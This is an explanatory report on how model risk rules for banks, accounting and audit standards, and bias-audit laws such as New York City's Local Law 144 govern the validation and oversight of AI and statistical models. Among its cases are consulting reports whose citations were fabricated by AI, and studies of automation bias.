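
The cycle works only if someone can make the developers change a model. Regulators use the term *effective challenge* for critical analysis by people who can get problems fixed. Under the US guidance, these people need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

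Banks usually divide the work among three groups. Developers build and test the model, and validators, often in the risk department, check it. Internal auditors examine whether the validators work rigorously and whether the bank follows its own policies, but they generally don't validate the model again. If the validators had reported the payment holidays and a manager had launched the model anyway, the internal auditors would look for a record of who overruled the validators and why.

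A separate review group does not guarantee an effective challenge. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades in its London office, after introducing a model that made them look about half as risky as before. The bank's own investigators reported in 2013 that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the model's measure of volatility. JPMorgan's model review group had approved the model after requiring only limited testing against past results.

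### What US regulators changed in April 2026

For 15 years, American banks followed guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2 in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It wrote the new guidance with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

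The regulators narrowed the definition of a model. A method now has to be complex, rest on statistical, economic or financial theory, and produce numerical estimates from data. Simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and fixed rules with no such theory behind them do not count. JPMorgan's risk model would still count because it used statistical theory, but its spreadsheet error shows how much damage a mistake in simple arithmetic can do. Our example bank's credit model would also count, but a rule to reject anyone above 10% probably would not count on its own.

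The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) puts the previous threshold at $1 billion. Smaller banks that use many models, or unusually complex ones, may still find it relevant.

A bank that ignores the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure from examiners' long practice of treating the 2011 guidance as if it were law.

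The new guidance is also less detailed. Orrick notes that it no longer explains how to analyse overrides (cases in which staff overrule a model) or how to verify a model's code. It also puts less emphasis on the independence of validators. The old guidance discussed their pay and reporting lines, whereas the new one says that the quality of validation depends on rigour "rather than on organizational structure". This is reasonable for a small bank with three analysts, but at a bank where validators' bonuses depend on launching products, the structure may well affect how rigorous they are.

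The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on safety and compliance issues. The general guidance still covers most credit models, but it doesn't address how a bank should decide whose mistakes matter more.

The regulators excluded generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, from SR 26-2. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls under its existing risk management. Other machine learning models remain covered. If a bank replaced its statistical credit model with a language model, SR 26-2 would therefore no longer apply, even though the new model would be harder to check. The bank would still have to obey lending law, including the duty to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision.

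### The missing request for information

In April the regulators promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The regulators do not appear to have published it by early December.

On 4 November the OCC, acting on its own, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean what the law calls artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks, which do not have to use it to assess themselves. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super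 Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework still shows banks what examiners may ask about.

The full text, which the OCC (2026) prepared with the help of AI, lets banks rank a system by what could go wrong, how much it can do alone and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Under the April definition, software that follows fixed rules usually isn't a model. The November approach seems better suited to finding hidden judgements, because a cut-off or a fixed rule can do as much harm as the estimate behind it.

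### Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions finalised Guideline E-23 in 2025. Both regulators cover more kinds of model than their American counterparts do.

| | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) | E-23 (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
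| Mainly covers | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks and similar firms that may calculate their capital requirements with their own models | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| A model's output | Quantitative estimates | Numbers or qualitative results | Any results |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Covered, along with other AI |

Under SS1/23, a named senior manager takes responsibility for the bank's whole approach to model risk. British banks must also consider similar controls for important rule-based calculations, even those that don't meet the definition of a model, so the bank's 10% cut-off would be harder to leave out of an inventory in London than in New York.

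SR 26-2 does not apply to the insurer with the résumé screener. If the insurer were Canadian and federally regulated, E-23 would probably cover the screener, because the guideline isn't limited to models that set prices or measure financial risk. States regulate American insurers, and many have adopted a 2023 bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for their AI systems, including validation and checks on vendors.

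None of these texts specifies how many wrong rejections are acceptable, so the institution makes that choice. The British and Canadian texts do make it more likely that an independent person will examine the system that reflects it.

### Validating a language model

Suppose the bank buys a language model to write a one-page memo about each small business that applies for a loan. A loan officer reads the memo and decides whether to approve the loan. This makes all three parts of validation harder.

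Validators can't assess the model's conceptual soundness in the usual way, because nobody can explain how billions of weights produce a sentence. They can still examine the parts the bank controls, such as the system prompt, the documents the software retrieves and the stated purpose of the memos. An instruction to "highlight risks" reflects a judgement about which errors are more acceptable, since it makes officers more likely to reject sound businesses.

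Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happened, but a memo has no single later event to match. Validators can check each claim in a sample of memos, but accurate memos may still lead to worse loans. To measure that, the bank could withhold the memos from loan officers for a random half of applications and compare the officers' decisions across the two halves. Losses would take years to appear, and the bank would still not know whether the businesses it rejected would have repaid.

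The vendor may also keep its training data, code and methods secret. Banks have had this problem with ordinary vendor models for decades. In SR 26-2, the regulators advise them to learn what they can about a model's design and to compare its outputs with real results. A bank can write audit rights and access to test results into its contract, though a small bank has little bargaining power with a large AI company. A bank could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, which gives it control over the version but makes it responsible for security and maintenance.

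A validation applies only to the version tested, so if the vendor changes the model, the bank may be using one that nobody has validated. Banks can ask the vendor for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and can rerun a set of test cases after each update.

The bank should test the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 400 cases wrong (5%) and the new one gets 32 wrong (8%). If the bank treats these as two unrelated samples, z is 1.7, and it might dismiss the difference as chance. If the new version fixed 9 of the old mistakes and made 21 new ones, the matched-pair formula gives (21 − 9)/√30, or 2.2, which is statistically significant. The bank should first run the old version twice to measure how much its results vary between runs.

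Morrison Foerster's account of the OCC framework describes similar adjustments. The frequency and independence of checks may depend on how fast a model changes, how much its answers vary and how much the bank relies on outside suppliers. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Before launch, a bank may write down what a system must not do, which data it can access and when a person has to step in.

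A person who reviews a model's output needs enough time to check it. An officer who has to approve 400 memos in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little to check a borrower's accounts. A bank that relies on human review therefore has to test the review as well, for example by planting errors in memos and counting how many the officers catch.

The US Food and Drug Administration takes another approach to updates. It lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan that describes future changes and how the maker will test them. The maker can then make those changes without a new application each time. This works when the maker knows roughly what will change, but a bank that rents a general-purpose language model usually doesn't know how the model will change.

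Banks that use the same vendor share its mistakes. In SR 26-2, the regulators advise each bank to assess its models as a group, because common data or assumptions can make several fail at once. But no bank can see how many of its competitors rely on the same language model.

### The dispute over the lighter approach

Banks had complained for years that examiners demanded too much paperwork for unimportant models. Time spent on these models leaves validators less time for important ones, such as those that decide who gets a loan. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" and better training for examiners, to relieve what it called "ungrounded concerns" about AI. The OCC (2025) told small banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models annually.

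Holding back a good model can also do harm. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes SR 11-7 as a response to the risk of using bad models and SR 26-2 as recognising the risk of not using models. If a new model would catch more fraud or approve more people who would repay, every month of validation delays those benefits. The harm from delay is easy to overlook because nobody complains about a model the bank never launched. According to the article, the rules on what banks do with AI outputs haven't changed.

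Critics reply that the regulators have said least about the newest models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that bankers must work out the risks of agentic AI themselves. It also cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but few people used generative AI in 2021, so the percentage is a poor guide to how likely a bank is to face such a suit.

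Another objection is that examiners may act too late. If they can't criticise a bank merely for skipping validation, they may have to wait until they can show that its conduct is unsafe or illegal. The flawed credit model might run for years before the losses became clear. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap other recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

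*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators have been asking banks how they use advanced models and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The concerns it describes are mainly cyberattacks and financial stability. An examiner looking for those would have little reason to ask how a credit model defines default.

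The states may fill part of the gap. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI. Most of those banks are too small to be the main audience for SR 26-2. State attorneys general also want federal action, and *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their request with the federal agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance.

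## What professionals answer for when they rely on automated analysis

A bank's validators answer to their employer, but accountants, auditors and consultants sign work that clients, investors and governments rely on. Professional rules hold them responsible for that work even if an AI tool did part of it. Since 2025, several of the largest firms have faced questions about reports that cited sources nobody could find.

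### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check the computer system behind its penalties for people on welfare benefits. Deloitte finished its report the following July. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media to errors in it, including citations of academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

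On 22 August 2025, a journalist sent DEWR a list of errors in Deloitte's work, according to letters in the department's *Documents released under FOI*. Deloitte had cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. It had also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title, to support a point about software design. According to the journalist, Carney's article argues against imposing excessive conditions on benefits.

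Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI for two publishing tasks, summarising a legal case and completing citations. It said the tools had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had approved AI only for analysing computer code. Deloitte also admitted that its staff had not followed the firm's own policy on telling clients about AI.

At least three checks therefore failed. Nobody at Deloitte looked up the references properly before delivery, the client did not know which parts to doubt, and officials published the report without noticing the errors. DEWR demanded the final instalment back, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte has refunded it. The refund was about A$97,600, or 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

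Deloitte corrected the references and the court summary, and stood by its findings. Rudge disagreed, and PQ Magazine's *AI errors 'star' in Deloitte report* quotes him as saying "You cannot trust the recommendations" when their foundation is flawed. The letters don't prove him right, because a report with bad footnotes can still contain sound analysis. But replacing a false reference with a real one doesn't show that anyone had read the real source before writing the recommendation. Deloitte's own chief risk officer also oversaw the review that cleared the findings. Deloitte told DEWR that the revised report described the AI use the department had approved, but did not mention the unapproved use in its list of changes.

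### Later cases

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a health care staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes fake studies attributed to real researchers. The Independent, a local news outlet, had investigated the report. *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) adds that Deloitte helped the government write its response to that investigation, so the government was not much of a check on the firm's work.

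In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a paper about AI agents that it had published the previous October. Sherman (2026) reports in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, had found fabricated and garbled citations among the paper's 45. GPTZero profits from publicity about such errors, but anyone can repeat its check by looking for the cited sources.

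Two newer cases are still accusations. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* concerns several PwC reports from 2024 to 2026. In November, Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026) reported claims that an Accenture paper contained up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

These cases don't show how often firms make such mistakes, because the cases came to light only when an outsider looked. Most involve invented sources, and if an AI summary had instead left out an awkward finding, probably nobody would have noticed.

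### The duties of an accountant who uses a tool

Most of the world's accountants follow a code of ethics written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), or national rules based on it. The board added provisions on technology in 2023, and they took effect in December 2024. An accountant who wants to use a tool's output must first determine whether the output is suitable for the purpose. Relevant questions include whether the accountant understands the tool well enough to explain it or can ask someone who does, whether anyone has tested the tool for this purpose, and whether its input data are appropriate.

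The code and the auditing standards together impose duties that are easy to apply to the Australian report:

| Duty | What it would have required |
|---|---|
| Competence | Knowing that a language model can invent a reference |
| Scepticism | Doubting an unfamiliar source that fits the argument perfectly |
| Sufficient evidence | Opening each source and finding the passage that supports the claim |
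| Review | Having a second person check, without relying on the same tool |
| Records | Noting what the tool produced and who checked it |
| Responsibility | Correcting the errors and bearing the cost, whoever made the tool |

The strictest rules cover audits of companies' accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) amended its standards in 2024 to cover "technology-assisted analysis". The changes apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so they first affect audits of 2026 accounts.

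Suppose an auditor's software searches 100,000 sales and picks out 500 that look unusual. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor must consider whether those 500 contain misstatements, point to a weak control or reveal a risk that the audit plan missed. Even if all 500 are correct, the auditor can't assume that the other 99,500 are too, because the software did not choose at random. An auditor who uses one analysis for two purposes, such as finding risks and proving that sales took place, must make sure it achieves both. The auditor must also evaluate electronic records that the company received from outsiders and gave to the auditor, since someone at the company could have changed them.

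The PCAOB's amendments mainly concern the analysis of records such as ledgers, and they leave open many questions about language models that other bodies have started to address. In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, published guidance on generative and agentic AI, which it calls the first from any audit regulator. Singapore's regulator issued its own guidance in October (Umesh, 2026, *Singapore’s ACRA issues guidance on responsible use of AI in audits*), and the American accountants' association did so the same month. The association's guidance also covers AI in financial reporting (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*), so American auditors have to think about their clients' tools as well as their own.

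### What the British guidance asks for

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes three ways a tool can damage an audit. Its output may be wrong, the auditor may misuse a correct output, or the firm's methods may allow a use that breaks auditing standards.

Misuse is easy to overlook. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises any it finds. An auditor who mistakes the lease summary for a summary of the whole contract may not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. Testing the tool's accuracy would not prevent this mistake, because the tool works as its designers intended.

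The FRC sorts wrong outputs into inventions, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. It defines distortion as misrepresenting what information means or implies, whether or not the errors are systematic. It also warns that information can become distorted as it passes through several components, even if each one works properly. If a tool has ten steps and each independently loses 3% of the relevant facts it receives, the final summary will contain only about 74% of them (0.97¹⁰). The FRC therefore suggests removing unnecessary steps and adding reviews along the way.

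The FRC accepts a higher risk of wrong outputs from a tool if using it makes the audit as a whole more likely to catch a serious error. Suppose 5 of an insurer's 1,000 contracts contain a large hidden obligation. An auditor who reads 60 contracts chosen at random has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the five. A tool that reads all 1,000 and recognises each obligation 90% of the time will almost certainly find at least one. However, if all five use the same unusual wording, the tool may miss all of them.

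Firms can reduce that danger by testing the tool on unusual cases before auditors use it. The FRC calls this certification, and it covers a tool only for a particular use. A firm that has certified a tool for summarising board minutes can't assume it will also work well on contracts. Like banks, audit firms usually can't inspect a vendor's training data, and they may need to certify a tool again when its model changes.

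The FRC gives an example of a tool that analyses board minutes. The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all the meetings, and then combines the results. The model is instructed to cite a passage for everything it includes and to keep any matter whose relevance is unclear. The last rule embeds the value judgement that leaving out something important is worse than wasting the auditor's time. That judgement is sensible here, and the auditor can find it because the firm wrote the rule down.

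Auditors should record that they used the tool and explain how its output influenced later work. Test records can stay in the firm's central files. The FRC's *AI in Audit* gives further guidance on documenting such tools. Audit records have long been expected to let an experienced auditor from outside the team understand what the team did and why. Because a language model's answers vary, it is safest to keep the answer with the instructions and the model version.

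The FRC states in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that "the human auditor is always accountable". The lawyers Ko and Singh (2026) specify that the firm and the partner in charge of the audit remain fully responsible, however autonomous the tool is.

### Firms count users, not improvements

Audit firms have little evidence about whether their automated tools make audits better. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how Britain's six largest audit firms approve these tools. All six had a process for testing tools before use, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. When they monitored tools, they mainly counted how many teams used the popular ones, typically for licensing purposes. One firm compared usage with targets, which it could have met even if the tool had made its audits worse.

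The review also found that some older tools had never been formally certified, and that only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their certification forms. Others said they explained the limitations in training materials. The firms answered in 2024, when they were using generative AI mostly for chatbots and similar aids, and they were already planning changes. The FRC has not accused them of poor work, and says its 2026 guidance is not a response to quality problems it had found.

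A tool's accuracy rate can mislead auditors when few transactions are abnormal. *Bias and ethics of AI systems applied in auditing* (Murikah, Nthenge and Musyoka, 2024), a review of 83 studies, discusses data in which 99.5% of transactions are normal. A tool that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate on such data but would miss every abnormal transaction. Developers sometimes add made-up suspicious transactions to get more examples, but these reflect somebody's opinion of what fraud looks like. A firm would learn more by measuring how many real misstatements its teams find with the tool and without it.

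Regulators may eventually ask for this kind of evidence after an audit fails. Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) notes that the FRC's latest review of its investigations contains a warning about AI. Recurring faults found in those investigations include too little scepticism and too little evidence, both of which long predate language models. A tool that produces a polished explanation in seconds could make either fault worse.

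### Automation bias

The duty to review guards against mistakes only if the reviewer notices them. People often miss them because of *automation bias*, a tendency to favour a computer's answer even when their own reasoning or other evidence casts doubt on it. The IESBA code lists it among the biases accountants should watch for.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured how AI suggestions affect radiologists' judgements. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories by how likely each was to show cancer. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

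| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did much better than the others but still got more than half of the cases wrong. A firm that has its most junior staff check AI output may therefore catch few of the errors. The experiment is a limited guide to accounting because nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and an auditor whose tool makes a mistake once a month might be even less alert.

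Professionals can also trust a tool too little. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Benjamin Commerford and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The radiologists may have responded differently because they could save effort by agreeing with the computer, while the auditors would have had to challenge a client. A general instruction to be more sceptical of AI could make the auditors' problem worse.

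The FRC suggests that reviewers form their own view of some or all of the material and compare it with the tool's output. For example, an auditor could list the main risks in a company's accounts before opening the AI's list. This takes longer, so it reduces the savings that made the tool attractive.

### Professionals who audit AI

Accountants also sell opinions on other people's AI systems. In an assurance engagement, a professional examines a subject against stated criteria and gives a formal conclusion for others to rely on. The usual international standard for subjects other than historical accounts, ISAE 3000, allows two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor might conclude that the insurer's résumé screener met the criteria in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only having found nothing to suggest that the screener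 failed to meet the criteria. A customer who sees "independently assured" in an advert may not know which level the company bought.

ISAE 3000 covers many subjects and does not explain how to test an AI system. The more specific ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It covers what their auditors must know and how much time an audit should take. This should make it harder to sell a certificate after a brief document review, but the certificate still doesn't cover the screener's outputs.

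In 2025 ISACA, an association for technology auditors, introduced a credential called Advanced in AI Audit for people who already hold certain audit qualifications. An exam can test whether candidates know what calibration is, but not whether they would tell an important client its system had failed. In most countries, anyone may offer to audit AI without a licence. The British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, only 84 of which specialised in it.

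Most of these auditors are paid by the companies they examine. A client who expects a bad report can choose another firm, and the auditor may hope to sell it other services. Hodge (2026), in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, reports that in November the Financial Reporting Council warned audit firms against overhyping their technology to sell additional services.

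Two existing rules remove some of these conflicts, though neither changes who chooses and pays the auditor. Under the IESBA code, a firm that audits a listed company's accounts may not sell the company a system whose output the firm might later have to audit. Certification bodies may not advise clients on the management systems they certify, and someone who has given such advice must generally wait two years before auditing the client.

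### Public audit offices

National audit offices avoid that problem because public money funds them and they report to the legislature. The Netherlands Court of Audit was among the first to examine government algorithms in detail. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it reported that only three met all its basic requirements. The other six exposed the government or the public to risks such as bias, data leaks and poor control over performance. The police, for example, did not check for bias in the system they used to predict where and when crimes were likely.

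The court publishes the framework it uses for such audits. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, list its five parts: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. They consider it very detailed but object that it does not cover AI's effect on human rights in general. They would also examine bias separately from other questions about the model and data. They note that existing standards for public auditors predate widespread use of AI, so two offices could examine the same system and ask different questions.

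More recently, Australia's audit office found in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) that the tax office had 43 AI models in use and had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of them. For those models, the tax office lacked one of the records it would need to show that someone had considered whether they treat taxpayers fairly, though a missing assessment doesn't prove that a model is unfair.

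### Who can be liable

A person harmed by an AI-assisted decision may have a claim against several parties, but the obstacles differ.

| Party | Possible basis for a claim | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Discrimination law, or a defect in the product | The customer made the final decision |
| Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Discrimination, consumer or data protection law | The person may not know that AI was involved |
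| Adviser | Breach of contract or negligence | Contracts and statutes may limit damages |
| Auditor | Breach of contract or negligence | The person harmed was not the client |

The first obstacle is at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that more than 100 employers using Workday's screening software rejected him. He sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that it only supplies tools and that its customers decide whom to hire.

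In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main discrimination claims to continue. She reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, the employers had given its software the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. In May 2025 she let Mobley seek out other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. That group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they show that a developer can't count on escaping a lawsuit by blaming its customers. An employer could still face a claim of its own.

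A 2024 European Union directive makes it easier to bring claims over defective software by holding software companies liable even if they were not negligent. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses, so it would not help a job applicant wrongly rejected by résumé-screening software.

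Advisers mainly answer to the client that hired them. DEWR could demand its money back because its contract with Deloitte tied the final payment to an acceptable report. A welfare recipient harmed by advice in such a report would have no contract to rely on. According to the letterhead on Deloitte's reply, a scheme under Australian professional standards law also limits the firm's liability.

Auditors are even better protected against claims by outsiders. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court decided that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on the audited accounts to buy shares. The audit existed to help shareholders as a group oversee the company, and the auditors' duty did not cover individual investment decisions. An applicant rejected by a screener that had passed an audit would probably have the same difficulty holding the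 auditor liable, unless the auditor had accepted responsibility towards applicants.

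## Whether audits find problems and change behaviour

Rejected job applicants can rarely sue the auditor of the tool that screened them, so an audit helps them only if it finds real problems and someone fixes them. New York City has the fullest public record of whether this happens, because it has required employers to commission bias audits of their automated hiring tools since July 2023.

### What New York City requires

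New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

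The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool selects people, the ratio compares selection rates in the usual way. If it gives scores, the auditor uses a *scoring rate*, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants:

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group.

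In the city's worked example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". About 54% of men and 45% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82. The gap is wider between Hispanic men, 75% of whom score above the median, and Asian women, 25% of whom do. The ratio for Asian women is therefore 0.33, though the example includes only 12 of them. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

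The median is also a poor substitute for a real cut-off. Suppose the insurer's screener scores 500 men and 500 women, and 250 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1. If the insurer interviews only the top 150 applicants and 110 of those are men, it selects 22% of the men and 8% of the women, a ratio of 0.36. The scoring rule does not require an auditor to calculate this second ratio.

The law doesn't require auditors to consider age or disability, or to check whether high scorers do the job well. Cen and Alur add that it doesn't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

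It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job applicant might. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice about their tools.

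The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where nobody can find it. It may also have paid for an audit and withheld the results, which would be a violation. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had chosen not to use its automated tools for jobs in New York. The law changed that employer's behaviour, but applicants benefited only if the people who replaced the software were fairer.

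Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. The researchers put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more.

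Selective publication could produce these results even if the tools were bad. Suppose half of all tools fail the four-fifths rule, and employers publish 20% of the audits that pass and 2% of those that fail. Ten of every 11 published audits would then show a pass.

### What was in 116 audits

Gerchick and colleagues analysed every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found that 53% of the 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule, although their abstract gives the impression that few audits reported a breach.

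The 53% figure is more compatible with nine low ratios out of 386 than it seems, because one study counted audits and the other counted ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, three of which are always 1 because they compare the top groups with themselves. If each of the other 20 had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 46% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios come from very small groups, so 53% isn't the share of tools that discriminate.

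The quality of the audits is a bigger concern. The city lets auditors use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real decisions, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results could not be used to assess the tool. Another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. No ratio can exceed 1 under the city's definition, but 54% of audits contained one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when it lacked demographic data on most applicants. The researchers found no published case of that auditor failing a tool.

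### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly.

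The 17 are potential violations that nobody has ruled on, and several may belong to one company. Even so, the gap is too wide for a few borderline judgements to explain. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review looked at employers that had published none.

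Applicants are supposed to report violations through the city's 311 telephone line. The Comptroller's staff made test calls, and 75% of them never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Six months earlier, Mayuga (2025), who ran the department at the time, had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had not received many complaints. Because the complaint line is so unreliable, a low count is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law. Mayuga also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job.

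The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it declined to set up a process for finding them without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate the 17 fully. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells audits under this law, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.)

Sam Levine took over as the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. So far the department's most visible work has been on prices and subscriptions. No fine under Local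 Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence that an audit can change companies' behaviour comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), a study that no company commissioned. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used them to test commercial gender-classification programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The programs misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but two of them misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. The published results named the companies.

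About a year after the first audit, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the photographs through the programs again and also tested programs from two more companies. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Error rate for darker-skinned women | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
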